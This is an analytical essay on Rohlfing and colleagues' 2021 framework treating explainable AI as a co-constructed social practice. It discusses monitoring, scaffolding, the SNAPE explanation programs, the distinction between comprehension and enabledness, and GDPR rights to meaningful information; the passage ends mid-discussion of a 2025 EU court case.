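# "Explanation as a Social Practice" (Rohlfing et al., 2021), a Framework for Explainable AI

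## The paper and its objections to earlier explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs and workings of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it treats an explanation as something a system produces and a person then reads, such as a chart, a list of the most influential factors, or a sentence of text. In *Explanation as a Social Practice*, Rohlfing et al. (2021) object to this view. They argue that the person who receives an explanation helps to make it, and that designers should build AI systems accordingly. The paper draws on linguistics, psychology and research on child development to propose a conceptual framework that others could test. It contains no new experiment or working system.

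Katharina Rohlfing of Paderborn University wrote "Explanation as a Social Practice" with 19 co-authors from Paderborn and Bielefeld, among them linguists, psychologists, sociologists, media scholars, economists and computer scientists. They submitted it to *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* in March 2020 and revised it twice. The journal put it online in December 2020 and printed it in September 2021. In 2021 the German Research Foundation (DFG) began funding a research centre on the same theme, TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", run jointly by the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. The DFG's project record, *TRR 318*, lists Rohlfing as spokesperson and all 20 authors among the centre's project heads. So the paper is close to being a research programme, which helps explain why it has many open questions.

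### What explainable AI offered around 2020

A deep-learning model passes its input through many layers of calculation, each feeding the next through nonlinear functions. Training sets the numbers in those layers, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. An expert can inspect every number and still be unable to tell why the model turned down one loan application and approved another. Rohlfing and colleagues give two reasons why this problem had become pressing by 2020. These models were making predictions that affected people's lives, in fields such as medicine and law, while researchers were documenting their mistakes and biases. The European Union had also passed its General Data Protection Regulation, which the authors read as giving citizens a basic right to transparency about algorithmic decisions.

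Computer scientists had mostly tried to explain AI systems with techniques that produce a picture. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide a single prediction among the input features, crediting each feature with its average contribution across all combinations of the others. A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case, so that a person can read the simple model instead. Both techniques produce the same output regardless of who is looking at it.

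Four terms recur in the debate. The *explainer* is the person or system that explains something to another person, the *explainee*. The *explanandum* is what needs explaining. The *explanans* is usually what does the explaining, but Rohlfing and colleagues use the word slightly differently, for how the explainer conceives and presents the explanandum. In their running example, a deep-learning system recommends a very unusual combination of further qualifications to a job-seeker. The system is the explainer, the job-seeker is the explainee, and the recommendation is, at least at first, the explanandum.

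### Miller's review of the social sciences

The idea that XAI should learn from research on how people explain things to each other was already circulating, largely through the work of the computer scientist Tim Miller. His review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

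Miller drew four findings from this literature. People ask contrastive questions about why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unspoken. They rarely expect the full set of causes, and pick out one or two. A cause satisfies them more than a probability does. Finally, explanations are social. Miller describes them as a transfer of knowledge within a conversation, fitted to what the explainer thinks the explainee already believes.

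An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller recounts, illustrates the last point. Participants read a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner, who was in fact a researcher. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George's character, some that the partner knew the circumstances of the fight, and some that the partner knew neither. Participants tended to mention the causes they thought the partner didn't know about.

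Rohlfing and colleagues started from a 2020 article by Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, who had concluded that no available method could meet every expectation of everyone involved. Sokol and Flach called for explanations that users could customise, whereas Rohlfing and colleagues wanted to know what happens between the two parties to an explanation while it is under way. They thought that three habits of the field hindered work on this question.

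### Accuracy and understanding

One habit was to call an explanation complete once it described the inside of a system accurately. Rohlfing and colleagues find four assumptions behind this standard:

- the explanandum exists in the world independently of any exchange between explainer and explainee;
- making information available is enough;
- available information secures understanding;
- understanding of this kind enables the explainee to act.

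If all four assumptions held, it would not matter who the explainee was or what goals or social role they had. The authors argue that the assumptions would be justified only for people who can already assess a system's mechanisms, consequences and risks, and most people cannot.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, gives a good example of the gap. A linear model is formally simple because it only multiplies factors by weights and adds the results, but with hundreds of factors it explains very little to a human reader.

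Rohlfing and colleagues cite no experiment in which an accurate description failed to produce understanding, and the evidence that Mueller and colleagues collected is mixed. In a 2012 study by Kulesza and colleagues, people used a music recommender and could correct it by giving feedback on, for example, a song's tempo or popularity. Those who had received a fuller account of how the recommender worked quickly came to understand it well, while the others failed to do so over five days. Yet the fuller account did not in itself make people better at correcting the recommender, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that the most effective participants learned by using it. Understanding did help, since the people whose understanding improved most corrected the recommender better and faster than the rest. The objection is therefore right that accurate descriptions guarantee nothing, but they can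 still help.

### Personalisation and change

By 2020 some XAI researchers had moved away from giving everybody the same explanation. They described the explainee by a set of variables, such as expertise, personality, motivation, social role or the time available, and adjusted the explanation to fit. A system can determine most of these before the exchange starts. Rohlfing and colleagues regard this as an improvement but not enough, because fixed traits don't capture how a person's understanding changes during an explanation. The person may know more after the third sentence than after the first, or may have become confused in a way that nobody foresaw.

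Many designers of explainable agents borrowed the concept of Theory of Mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, from psychology. According to Rohlfing and colleagues, this led designers to concentrate on the moment when one party infers what the other wants. They argue that the mental states of both parties can change, converge or drift apart as the exchange goes on. They therefore want designers to represent the explainee's traits as well as their current level of understanding, and to keep revising their estimate of that understanding.

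The experiment with George offers limited support for tracking a user's understanding during an explanation. Participants learned what their partner knew before they began, so the result shows only that people tailor an explanation in advance, which personalisation already does. Rohlfing and colleagues rely instead on studies of conversation in general, and concede that those findings still need to be verified for explanations. The claim that understanding changes during an explanation hardly needs an experiment, but the paper leaves open the empirical question of whether a system that tracks the change explains better than one with a good profile of the user.

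### Gaps that nobody fixed in advance

The remaining objection is to the usual view of what an explanation is for, which is that the explainer supplies a definite piece of knowledge the explainee lacks. Rohlfing and colleagues think this view fits scientific explanation, which aims at an exact and complete account of a phenomenon identified beforehand. Everyday explanation is looser and gives only enough of the causes for the other person to see why something happened. The gap in knowledge may emerge only as the two people talk, and clearing up one point can expose another, so the explanandum (the thing to be explained) becomes, in their phrase, a "moving target".

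The job-seeker, for example, might want the reasons behind the strange recommendation so that she can challenge it, or she might only want to know what to do next. Once she has learned something about health services, say, she might have questions that she could not have asked at the outset. A designer cannot tell in advance which of these needs the system will have to meet. This is also why, according to Rohlfing et al., a shallow explanation sometimes works better than an elaborate one.

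The example is persuasive, but whether XAI had "focused mainly on scientific explanations", as the paper also claims, depends on how one defines a scientific explanation. Miller, whom the paper cites for the distinction, defines an everyday explanation as one that explains why a particular event or decision occurred, and a scientific explanation as one that deals with general relationships. By that definition, Shapley values and local surrogates are everyday explanations, since both deal with single predictions. They count as scientific only if an explanation is made scientific by having a fixed question and a standard of accuracy. Rohlfing and colleagues need this second definition, and under it their description of the field seems fair.

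Miller's review also contains an invented dialogue in which the explanandum changes as each answer prompts a new question. A user asks why a program labelled an image as a spider rather than a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how the program arrived at eight, how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and finally why it did not answer "octopus". Miller concludes that such a system must keep track of what it has already explained. He does not argue that the user and the program are working out together what needs explaining.

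### Interactive explanation before 2020

Rohlfing and colleagues write that "hardly any framework exists" for an explanation that both partners shape. This claim is the least fair part of their case, because researchers had already been building interactive explanation systems for about thirty years.

The best example is EDGE, a program by Alison Cawsey that explained electronic circuits. Carberry describes how it worked in a review of Cawsey's 1992 book, *Explanation and Interaction*. The user stated a level of expertise, and EDGE began with a stereotype of what people at that level usually know. It planned the explanation in pieces and delivered one before it had finished planning the rest. It used the user's responses, including answers to its questions, to update its record of what the user knew, and could also revise the presumed level of expertise. If an explanation failed, EDGE could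 withdraw an assumption about the user or try a different approach. Cawsey's *Generating Interactive Explanations* (1991) reported that users could also interrupt the program, which would deal with the interruption and then resume.

Rohlfing and colleagues cite Cawsey's book. They credit it with fitting explanations to the user's knowledge, the object in focus and the roles of the participants, and add that all of these "can be determined beforehand". They then present revision during the exchange as something their own approach requires. But Cawsey's EDGE system already revised its model of the user during the exchange, so the contrast is unfair.

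Users interacted with EDGE through menus, and Carberry notes that they had little scope to direct the explanation. Miller calls the evaluation anecdotal because it used a small group of people and no formal comparison.

EDGE was not the only earlier example. Miller's review covers Douglas Walton's formal rules for explanatory dialogue, which include a closing stage where the explainer examines whether the explainee has understood. In 2015, Arioua and Croitoru turned these rules into a formal system that keeps a running record of what each party understands. Mueller and colleagues trace the view of explanation as cooperative problem solving to Ford in 1990 and Brézillon in 1994, and treat explaining as a process in which both sides adapt. They also insist that a text or diagram is not an explanation in itself and can become one only through the interaction of what the explainer offers with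 the learner's knowledge, goals and situation. This is very close to the objection about accuracy. Rohlfing and colleagues do not cite this work, which appeared a year before they submitted their manuscript.

The criticism mostly holds, though, for XAI at the time the paper was written. Miller had observed in 2018 that the new wave of research had not yet really taken up interactive explanation. He suspected that the models were the cause. Earlier systems reasoned with explicit rules and goals, which suit dialogue, whereas researchers working on neural networks concentrated on simplifying models that no one could read. The complaint was still relevant when *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) urged practitioners to treat explanation as a situated design process, and to ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it.

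Rohlfing and colleagues cite one figure to support their view that the field lacked a theory. *Explainable Agents and Robots*, a 2019 literature review by Sule Anjomshoae, Amro Najjar, Davide Calvaresi and Kary Främling, reports that 39% of the studies it examined did not rely on any theoretical background for generating explanations. Rohlfing and colleagues infer that theories were lagging behind what designers already recognised as appropriate. The figure is weak support for this because it covers only research on explainable agents and robots, a small part of XAI, and is equally compatible with Miller's diagnosis that usable theories existed but engineers did not read them.

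Each of the three objections had a precedent, but Rohlfing and colleagues give the explainee a larger role than earlier work did. EDGE could revise its estimate of what the user knew, but the topic remained the circuit. In "Explanation as a Social Practice", the explainer and explainee also settle what needs explaining and what sort of understanding would count as success, a process the paper calls *co-construction*. The paper describes two mechanisms for this process, monitoring and scaffolding, sketches a formal model, and places each exchange within the roles and routines that people bring to explanations in general. Earlier researchers had worked on several of these pieces separately. Rohlfing and colleagues combined them in one framework and addressed it to people who build machine-learning systems, most of whom had not been thinking about conversation.

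## How explainer and explainee build an explanation together

Rohlfing and colleagues define co-construction as the process in which explainer and explainee build an explanation from the knowledge, values and assumptions each brings and the understanding that emerges between them. The two negotiate both what is being explained (the explanandum) and what explains it (the explanans), sometimes openly, when one asks a question, and sometimes tacitly.

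In the job-seeker example, the deep-learning system is meant to improve the mix of qualifications across a whole group of clients. It looks at people with similar characteristics and recommends the unusual combination as the best available strategy. Suppose the job-seeker asks why she got this combination, and the system answers that it compared her with similar clients. She may now wonder whether the advice serves her or the group, and this becomes what needs explaining.

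A system that only answered her new question would do little co-construction. Her question also has to change what counts as a successful explanation, and so what the system offers next. Rohlfing and colleagues think the partners also work out which facts about the context matter while they talk. Designers usually treat context as a collection of facts about the user and the surroundings. In 2020 the authors knew of no computational approach that used context in the co-constructed sense.

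All of this happens through monitoring and scaffolding on the *microlevel*, their name for the turn-by-turn course of a single explanation.

### Monitoring

Monitoring means watching the partner's reactions for signs of understanding or misunderstanding. According to Rohlfing and colleagues, an explainer predicts how the explainee will react, then reshapes the explanans depending on whether the prediction was right. If the system suggests a course in health administration and predicts a question about the cost, but the job-seeker asks what health administrators do, the explanation started too far ahead and the system needs to go back. The job-seeker's gestures and other nonverbal signals are also reactions the system can use, so she can steer the explanation without stating what she wants.

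The figure Rohlfing et al. cite for the value of monitoring comes from a Lego experiment in Clark and Krych's *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (2004). One student, the director, told another, the builder, how to assemble ten small models that only the director could see. In 28 pairs the two could talk freely, and in half of these a barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director. In ten further pairs the director recorded the instructions, and the builder worked from the recording later, free to pause and rewind.

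Builders who worked from a recording got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% for builders who could talk with a director who could not see the blocks. This is the eightfold difference that Rohlfing and colleagues report. The errors seem to have come mainly from the instructions. The first builder to use the worst recording got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave it to a second builder, he got nine wrong. Directors could study each model for as long as they wanted before speaking, but this did not make up for the missing feedback.

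But the comparison removes more than monitoring, because a director who records instructions cannot follow the builder's progress and the builder cannot ask questions. The eightfold difference therefore measures the value of interaction as a whole. Comparing the pairs who could talk is a narrower test, since they differed only in what they could see. When the director could see the blocks, the average time per model fell from 194 to 90 seconds, but errors hardly changed (five wrong models against seven, out of 140 in each group). Conversation was therefore enough for accuracy in this task. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference, which is a reason for designers to be cautious about tracking understanding from a user's face.

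The videotapes show how the pairs saved time. A builder could check a block's position without having to ask, by holding it above the spot where she thought it belonged. The director would then confirm or correct the position, often changing a sentence midway to do so.

The Lego task may be closer to explanation than Rohlfing and colleagues allow, since elsewhere in the paper they count giving instructions as a type of everyday explanation. The bigger obstacle to applying the result is that the position of a Lego block can be checked by looking, while the job-seeker's understanding of a recommendation produces no visible result to check.

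The system would have to rely on weaker signals, such as a nod. Clark and Krych distinguish four things a speaker needs from a listener: attention, recognition of the words, understanding of what the speaker means, and willingness to respond to it. Evidence for one is also evidence for those before it, but not for those after it, so a nod may show only that the job-seeker is listening. She may also nod because she feels she should. Rohlfing and colleagues point out that an explainee comes under pressure at some point to demonstrate understanding. They suggest this pressure may be weaker with a machine, and cite a study by Howley and colleagues in which students asked a robot more questions than they asked a human teacher.

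### Scaffolding

An explainer who notices that the job-seeker is lost still has to decide how to help her. For this, Rohlfing and colleagues borrow the concept of scaffolding from research on how adults teach children. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, used the term for help that lets a child or novice complete a task they could not manage alone. The tutor first breaks the task down, then concentrates on the parts within the learner's range. Wood and colleagues held that a tutor therefore needs "a theory of the task or problem and how it may be completed". Drawing on other work on learning, Rohlfing and colleagues add that help should be pitched just above what the learner can already do and withdrawn as the learner takes over.

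For the job-seeker, scaffolding might mean first explaining that the system compared her with similar clients, and introducing the wider group's qualifications only once she understands this. If the system later sent her another recommendation, she should need less help to question it.

To choose a first step, the system needs a *partner model*, a changing picture of what the other person knows and needs. Rohlfing and colleagues suggest deriving it from earlier experience with the same topic, the same person or the same kind of role. The system uses the model to form hypotheses about how to explain, which it confirms, refines or rejects during the exchange. As an example of such adjustment, they cite a study by Pitsch and colleagues in which parents demonstrating an action to their children made larger movements to regain a child's wandering attention. Rohlfing and colleagues concede that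 they have no findings on which forms of scaffolding occur in explanations, or on what governs them.

Rohlfing et al. also extend the concept of scaffolding so that both partners scaffold each other. In Wood and colleagues' account, the more competent partner helps the less competent one. In Rohlfing et al.'s account, the explainee's signals help the explainer adjust or end the explanation, and either partner can supply information that the other lacks. The extension makes most sense where the explainee knows more. For example, the job-seeker knows whether she could move to another city or study in the evenings, and the system may not have this information. But calling every puzzled look a scaffold seems too broad, because the explainee doesn't fit the look to the explainer's abilities or withdraw it once the explainer has learned enough. Rohlfing et al. say very little about how an explainee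 scaffolds beyond giving such signals.

Scaffolding is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the explanandum is open. A tutor who has a theory of how to complete the task knows what the learner should achieve. But the job-seeker and the system are supposed to find out together whether she needs reasons, a way to object, or a plan for next month, and until they do, there is no defined task to break into steps.

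### The formal model

Rohlfing and colleagues put the two mechanisms into a short notation, in which ER stands for the explainer, EE for the explainee and *t* for a moment in the exchange:

- $C_{EE}[t]$ is the explainee's conception of the explanandum. It changes over time, and the explainer has no direct access to it.
- $C_{ER}$ is the explainer's own conception of the explanandum.
- $M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])$ is the explainer's model of the explainee's conception, which the explainer infers from signals.
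- $G_{ER}[t]$ is the goal, meaning what the explainer wants the explainee to understand. It can change too.
- $\Delta(G_{ER}[t], M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t]))$ is the difference between the goal and the inferred model.

The explainer picks up a signal from the explainee, updates the inferred model of the explainee's understanding, compares it with the goal and chooses the next piece of help accordingly. The explainer infers this model through monitoring and tries to reduce the difference between it and the goal through scaffolding.

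An invented case, which is not in the paper, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the goal consists of four points:

1. The system compared the job-seeker with similar clients.
2. It ranked this combination of qualifications above the alternatives.
3. It was improving the mix of qualifications across a whole group.
4. She is free to turn the recommendation down.

She has understood the first two points. When the system explains the third, she nods politely without following, and the system counts three points as understood. The real difference is now two points, but the estimated difference is one. The system explains the fourth point, she understands it, and the estimated difference falls to zero. The explanation ends even though she hasn't understood the third point, which would have given her the most reason to object. The loop relies on the explainer's estimate throughout, so it works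 only as well as the explainer reads the explainee's signals.

The paper defines no measure of the difference, so the example used a count of points for convenience. A count would not be enough in general, because holding a false belief is a different problem from lacking a true one. The job-seeker might, for example, wrongly believe that the system had picked the courses because of her age. Rohlfing and colleagues list the missing parts as research questions: how the explainer infers the explainee's conception, computes the difference, reacts to it and revises the goal. They also say that the formal model leaves out the *macrolevel*, the established roles, expectations and sequences that people bring to an explanation.

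"Explanation as a Social Practice" describes both partners as monitoring and scaffolding each other, but in its notation only the explainer has a goal and a model of the other person. The paper does not mention this gap. The notation has no term for what the explainee, here a job-seeker, thinks the system knows, or for what she wants to find out. If she starts to wonder whom the advice serves, the formal model can represent this only as a change in the explainer's goal. She is in effect a quantity to estimate, which is close to the passive role the framework was meant to replace. A symmetrical version would need a goal $G_{EE}[t]$ and a model $M_{EE}$ for the explainee, and some rule for how the two goals become one. Without these, the mathematics does not cover the joint construction of the explanandum, the framework's most distinctive idea.

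The paper is also inconsistent about where scaffolding belongs. It treats scaffolding as a microlevel mechanism in the main text, but says in the conclusion that it "operates on a macrolevel" because the explainer starts with some ideas about how to fill the gap. Both can be true if the first plan comes from routine and the explainer then revises it turn by turn, which is roughly how the paper's conclusion continues. But a programmer would need to know which part to store in advance and which to compute during the exchange.

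### SNAPE, a program that runs the loop

An updated version of *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) cites two later proposals for modelling monitoring and scaffolding in software. *Towards a Computational Architecture for Co-Constructive Explainable Systems* (Booshehri, Buschmeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from MAPE-K, a standard design for self-adjusting software that monitors, analyses, plans and executes using a shared store of knowledge. Robrecht and Kopp had already worked out the calculations for one case in *SNAPE* (2023). Kopp also co-wrote "Explanation as a Social Practice".

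SNAPE explains the board game Quarto. It stores the game as a network of small facts, such as "Quarto is a board game", and groups them into blocks. Robrecht and Kopp took the blocks from recorded explanations between people. Within a block, SNAPE treats the choice of the next utterance as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of making choices step by step when their outcomes are uncertain. The process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each new state, and a reward for each state.

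Every fact in the block has a level of understanding, which starts empty. SNAPE can introduce a new fact or deepen one it has already introduced by repeating it, adding information or giving an example. The partner model includes values for the user's expertise and attentiveness. Attentiveness affects how likely the user is to take in a deepening move, and expertise and the complexity of the fact determine how much the move helps.

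For a fact of complexity 2 and a user with expertise 0.8 and attentiveness 0.5, SNAPE's formulas give the fact a level of 0.4 once it is introduced. Repeating the fact then has a 45% chance of raising the level to 0.58. Giving an example can raise it further, to about 0.66, but has only a 20% chance of succeeding. SNAPE simulates many possible sequences of moves and picks the move with the best expected outcome.

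The goal is for every fact in a block to pass 0.75, at which point the block is finished. Until then, each state carries a penalty equal to the number of facts still below that level. The stored levels correspond to $M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])$, and the penalty supplies the missing definition of the difference between them and the goal.

After each utterance, the user can give positive feedback, negative feedback or none. Positive feedback sets the fact to 0.9, and negative feedback returns it to its initial state. If the user gives none, SNAPE uses a level it calculates from the partner model. SNAPE also updates the partner model at the end of each block. For example, it averages the old attentiveness value with the share of utterances the user responded to, so a user who started at 0.9 and responded to four out of ten utterances drops to 0.65. Because these values affect the probabilities, SNAPE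 then has a new decision problem to solve, which is why Robrecht and Kopp call the process non-stationary.

SNAPE would also mistake the job-seeker's polite nod for understanding, because a single positive response lifts a fact above the threshold and the program then stops working on it. The design allows for blocks that check understanding, but Robrecht and Kopp left these out of their tests.

Those tests used simulated users. Robrecht and Kopp started SNAPE with one of three partner models, gave it one of three patterns of feedback, and ran each combination ten times. The same pattern of feedback led to roughly the same final estimate of expertise, whichever model SNAPE started with. In sample dialogues about the game board, SNAPE needed four utterances for an attentive expert and eight for a distracted beginner. The simulations show that the partner model adapts to the feedback, but they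 cannot show that anybody understood Quarto.

The successor program, described in *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025), models the user with probabilities instead of fixed values, so it can represent how uncertain it is about the user. It also models cognitive load, the demand on a person's working memory. Users can now type questions, and the latest version estimates cognitive load partly from how slowly they type and how much they delete.

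The same three authors tested that version on 199 people in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026). One group read each fact once and could not respond. A second group could respond, but the program updated only its record of what they knew. For the third group, it updated the whole partner model. Only the third group understood the game significantly better than the first. The second group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so the study cannot establish that the richer partner model caused the third group's gain. Both adaptive versions took almost twice as many turns as the fixed one, so some of the gain may have come from longer exposure. However, the second group's explanations were just as long and brought no significant gain, which suggests that length alone was not enough.

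The 2026 article also describes an earlier online study of the original SNAPE, relevant to whether tracking a user works better than starting with a good profile. Versions that adapted once and that kept adapting both improved general understanding of the game, but only the one that kept adapting significantly improved deep understanding. This gives some support, at least for a board game, to Rohlfing and colleagues' emphasis on change during an explanation.

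Neither program negotiates what needs explaining. The designers chose the topic and listed the facts, as with the circuits in Cawsey's EDGE three decades earlier. Users could occasionally see this in the 2026 study. The program would correctly identify a typed question but explain something else first, because the answer was complex and the user had not yet grasped the facts it depended on. A human teacher might make the same choice but would probably say so, and the authors plan to have the program do the same.

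## Social roles and the kinds of understanding an explanation should produce

Pupils expect a teacher who postpones a question to say so. They bring that expectation from earlier lessons, along with a rough idea of who may interrupt and when the explanation is over. Rohlfing and colleagues place such expectations on the macrolevel, which their formal model leaves out. These expectations are why they call explanation a *social practice*, meaning an established but flexible pattern of joint action toward a goal. The pattern exists before any two people take it up, and someone who knows it can guess what comes next and what the other person is trying to do.

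### Five conversational tasks

Rohlfing and colleagues take the pattern for explanations from the linguist Miriam Morek, who published a book in 2012 on how children explain things. Morek identified five tasks, or "jobs", that the participants carry out together:

1. They establish that the topic is relevant.
2. They constitute the explanandum, which means settling what needs explaining.
3. They set out the relations involved, which can be procedural, conceptual or causal.
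4. They close the explanation.
5. They move on to other talk.

A chart of Shapley values helps only with the third task. Its designer has assumed that the user already cares about the prediction and has the right question, and the chart has no way to detect whether the explanation was enough for her. In Morek's list, both people take part in closing the explanation, but even SNAPE, the program that explains a board game, finishes a block of facts when its own estimate of the user passes a threshold.

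The list of five tasks fits awkwardly with the claim that the explanandum changes during an explanation, since the participants settle it in the second task, before they set out any relations. Rohlfing and colleagues reply that the sequence is not rigid, but a program would still need a rule for when to return to the second task, and they do not give one. They also offer no evidence that people expect the same five tasks from a machine.

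One of the paper's two additions to Miller's review builds on the five tasks. Miller described explanation as a transfer of knowledge. Rohlfing and colleagues agree that the transfer is essential but count it as only one of the five tasks.

Rohlfing et al. also try to explain where people's expectations come from. Miller had written that people rely on "certain biases" and "social expectations" when they give or judge explanations, which Rohlfing et al. find vague. They propose that these expectations arise because explaining is a practice, built up from routines that have worked before. If they are right, the designer of a system for an employment agency should study how advisers and clients talk to each other there, as well as how individuals reason in a laboratory. But the paper has no data showing that practices account for these biases better than individual psychology does. Miller had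 already linked explanations to conversational routines, too, so the disagreement is fairly small.

### Roles, status and institutions

Explanations usually take place within a larger setting, such as a school, a workplace or a job-training scheme. According to Rohlfing and colleagues, the setting determines how much time and money the participants have, their reputation and what they can do. It also gives them roles and obligations. Tutors, for instance, ask questions and expect their pupils to answer.

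An explanation therefore has to suit the explainee's position as well as her knowledge. Suppose the job-seeker and her caseworker know equally little about the system that recommended the unusual qualifications. The caseworker may need reasons she can defend to a supervisor, while the job-seeker may need to know whether she will lose money if she refuses the recommendation. A system that modelled only what each of them knew would give them the same explanation.

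Participants can also change their usual roles, since each exchange either confirms those roles or shifts them a little. If the job-seeker asks whom the advice serves and gets an answer, she has called the agency to account and is no longer simply a client receiving guidance. Explaining can therefore alter social relations and power, and the authors conclude that every act of explaining has a normative side.

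The framework does not specify which norms a system should follow, or give a designer a way to decide when to follow a practice and when to work against it. If clients at an agency rarely challenge a recommendation, for example, a system that faithfully reproduces the local practice will not encourage them to start. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, the later paper by Buschmeier and colleagues, at least identifies the problem. It recommends that explainers take account of inequalities between social groups and their unequal access to resources, although its model covers only what happens in an individual's mind.

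Rohlfing and colleagues suggest that software represent both the macrolevel and the microlevel. A stored protocol would guide the dialogue, and the system would adjust it during the exchange and carry information over to later explanations. The protocol would also differ depending on whether the user has to understand an action or a concept.

### How a car works and what it is for

The difference between understanding an action and understanding a concept became central to the group's later work, but the 2021 paper only sketches it. The paper states in one sentence that understanding can range "from enabling a further action to comprehension of relationships and procedures", but does not define these two kinds or explain how they are related.

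The paper gives more space to a related contrast, between how an artefact works and what it is for. An account of a car's engine describes mechanisms and can be objectively right or wrong. A driving instructor needs only the mechanisms that matter for driving, but has to relate them to a *use plan*, the goal and purpose for which people designed the car. Rohlfing and colleagues hold that people ascribe this purpose based on social norms and what they want to do, and that it is not an objective part of the car. They think XAI needs both sorts of information, especially if it is meant to support people's autonomy, and note that an explainer may begin with the mechanism and end with the function.

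This distinction also differs from the one between comprehending and being able to act. For example, a passenger can know what the brake is for but be unable to stop the car safely.

### Comprehension and enabledness

Buschmeier and colleagues supplied the missing definitions in a 2023 preprint, which they later revised. *Comprehension* is "knowing that", which a person can put into words. *Enabledness* is "knowing how" to do or decide something, and part of it may be tacit. They adapted this distinction from research on learning, which separates conceptual from procedural knowledge. Each type can range from shallow to deep, and what counts as deep depends on the subject and the person's goal.

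The paper's main example is a short program that prints the song "99 bottles". It sets a counter to 99 and enters a *while-loop*, a set of instructions that the computer repeats as long as a condition holds. In this program, the counter must be above zero. On each pass the program prints the current number of bottles, subtracts one and prints the new number.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knowing that the instructions repeat while the counter is above zero | Seeing that the loop changes the very counter its condition depends on; noticing that the program prints "1 bottles"; realising that a similar loop could retry a download until it is complete |
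| Enabledness | Making the song start at 77, or count down in twos | Fixing "1 bottles" by rearranging lines and combining several loops |

A person's comprehension and enabledness can each be shallow or deep, which gives four combinations that the authors draw as four fields. A beginner is shallow on both. An experienced programmer who never studied algorithms may write correct stopping conditions without being able to justify them, which is deep enabledness with shallow comprehension. Someone who fully understands the stopping condition but cannot write it in another form has deep comprehension with shallow enabledness. The authors regard deep comprehension together with deep enabledness as the precondition for *agency*, the ability to control situations flexibly in pursuit of one's own goals.

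Rohlfing et al. argue that the two types of understanding depend on each other, and their example supports this in a way they do not mention. They list counting down in twos as a shallow skill, and it takes a single edit. But 99 is odd, so the counter goes from 1 to −1, and the song ends with "-1 bottles of liquid on the wall". A learner who can make the edit still needs some comprehension of the loop to see why this happens and fix it.

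Buschmeier and colleagues argue that trying out code improves a beginner's grasp of what it means, and that a better grasp makes the next attempt more successful. They compare this to the way children use progress in one part of language, such as its sounds, to make progress in another, such as grammar. They also think skill without comprehension soon reaches a limit. A person who cannot program may manage to run a script by putting ready-made commands in the right places, and may even do it again in a slightly different setting. But to solve a really new problem, she would have to choose the right source of help and ask it a precise question, which requires understanding some concepts.

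Comprehension without practice has limits too. Someone can know a lot about spinning wheels, fibres and the principle of twist but not know how fast to draw out the wool. Others have the relevant knowledge but fail to recognise when to use it.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They point out that comprehension can be observed only through what a person can do, such as summarising a text. This is a good reason to test comprehension through performance, but it does not show that comprehension depends on skill.

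Comprehension and enabledness also do not always increase together. As a skill becomes automatic, people may lose access to the knowledge behind it. Native speakers of English know when to say "I am eating" and when to say "I eat", but many could not explain the choice. "Explanation as a Social Practice" uses native speakers to illustrate deep enabledness with shallow comprehension, but then states that the extreme form of this combination has no real-life cases. The two statements are compatible only if the second is limited to complex skills that people acquire through explanations, which is roughly how the paper introduces it. Native speakers fall outside that limit because they learn the present progressive as young children without having it explained.

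### Transparency and autonomy

The 2021 paper mostly refers to agency as autonomy. Rohlfing and colleagues extend their objection about accuracy to the transparency that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. They argue that disclosure alone leaves many people no better able to act, so designers who want to support autonomy should decide what to disclose from the perspective of the person who wants to know. This can mean disclosing less, because partial knowledge may be enough for someone to act quickly and accurately. The paper offers no evidence for the further claim that explanations fitted to a person's purpose would make her more autonomous.

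The authors warn, without elaborating, that empowerment should not add to the burdens that legal and ethical requirements already create. A bank-loan scenario invented by Buschmeier and colleagues illustrates the danger. An automated system turns down a client, who then asks it how the result would change with a different income, loan amount or repayment period. She discovers that small changes to several of these may work better than a large change to one. Eventually she can predict the system's decisions and work out which loans she could get.

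Rohlfing et al. rightly count this as a gain in agency. But the client had to know how to ask such questions and how to use the answers, and they acknowledge that the responsibility for understanding rested entirely with her. They expect a co-constructive system to take over part of this work by guiding her. She would still have to put time and effort into using the bank's software to find out why the bank refused her, and a client who could put in less would end up with less autonomy.

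### Explanations that allow a person to object

Fitting information to a person's purpose also risks leaving out what she needs to contest a decision. If the job-seeker only wants to know what to do next, a well-fitted explanation tells her how to enrol but may never mention the system's group-wide aim, which is her best ground for objecting. Rohlfing and colleagues would let her ask for reasons instead, but she wouldn't think to ask unless she already suspected something was wrong.

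EU law fixes part of an explanation's purpose in advance. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If such a decision is necessary for a contract, or the person has consented to it, they must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

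The Court of Justice of the EU had to decide what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK, an Austrian woman, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the referring Austrian court, the information the firm sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The explanation was easy to read but did not match the decision.

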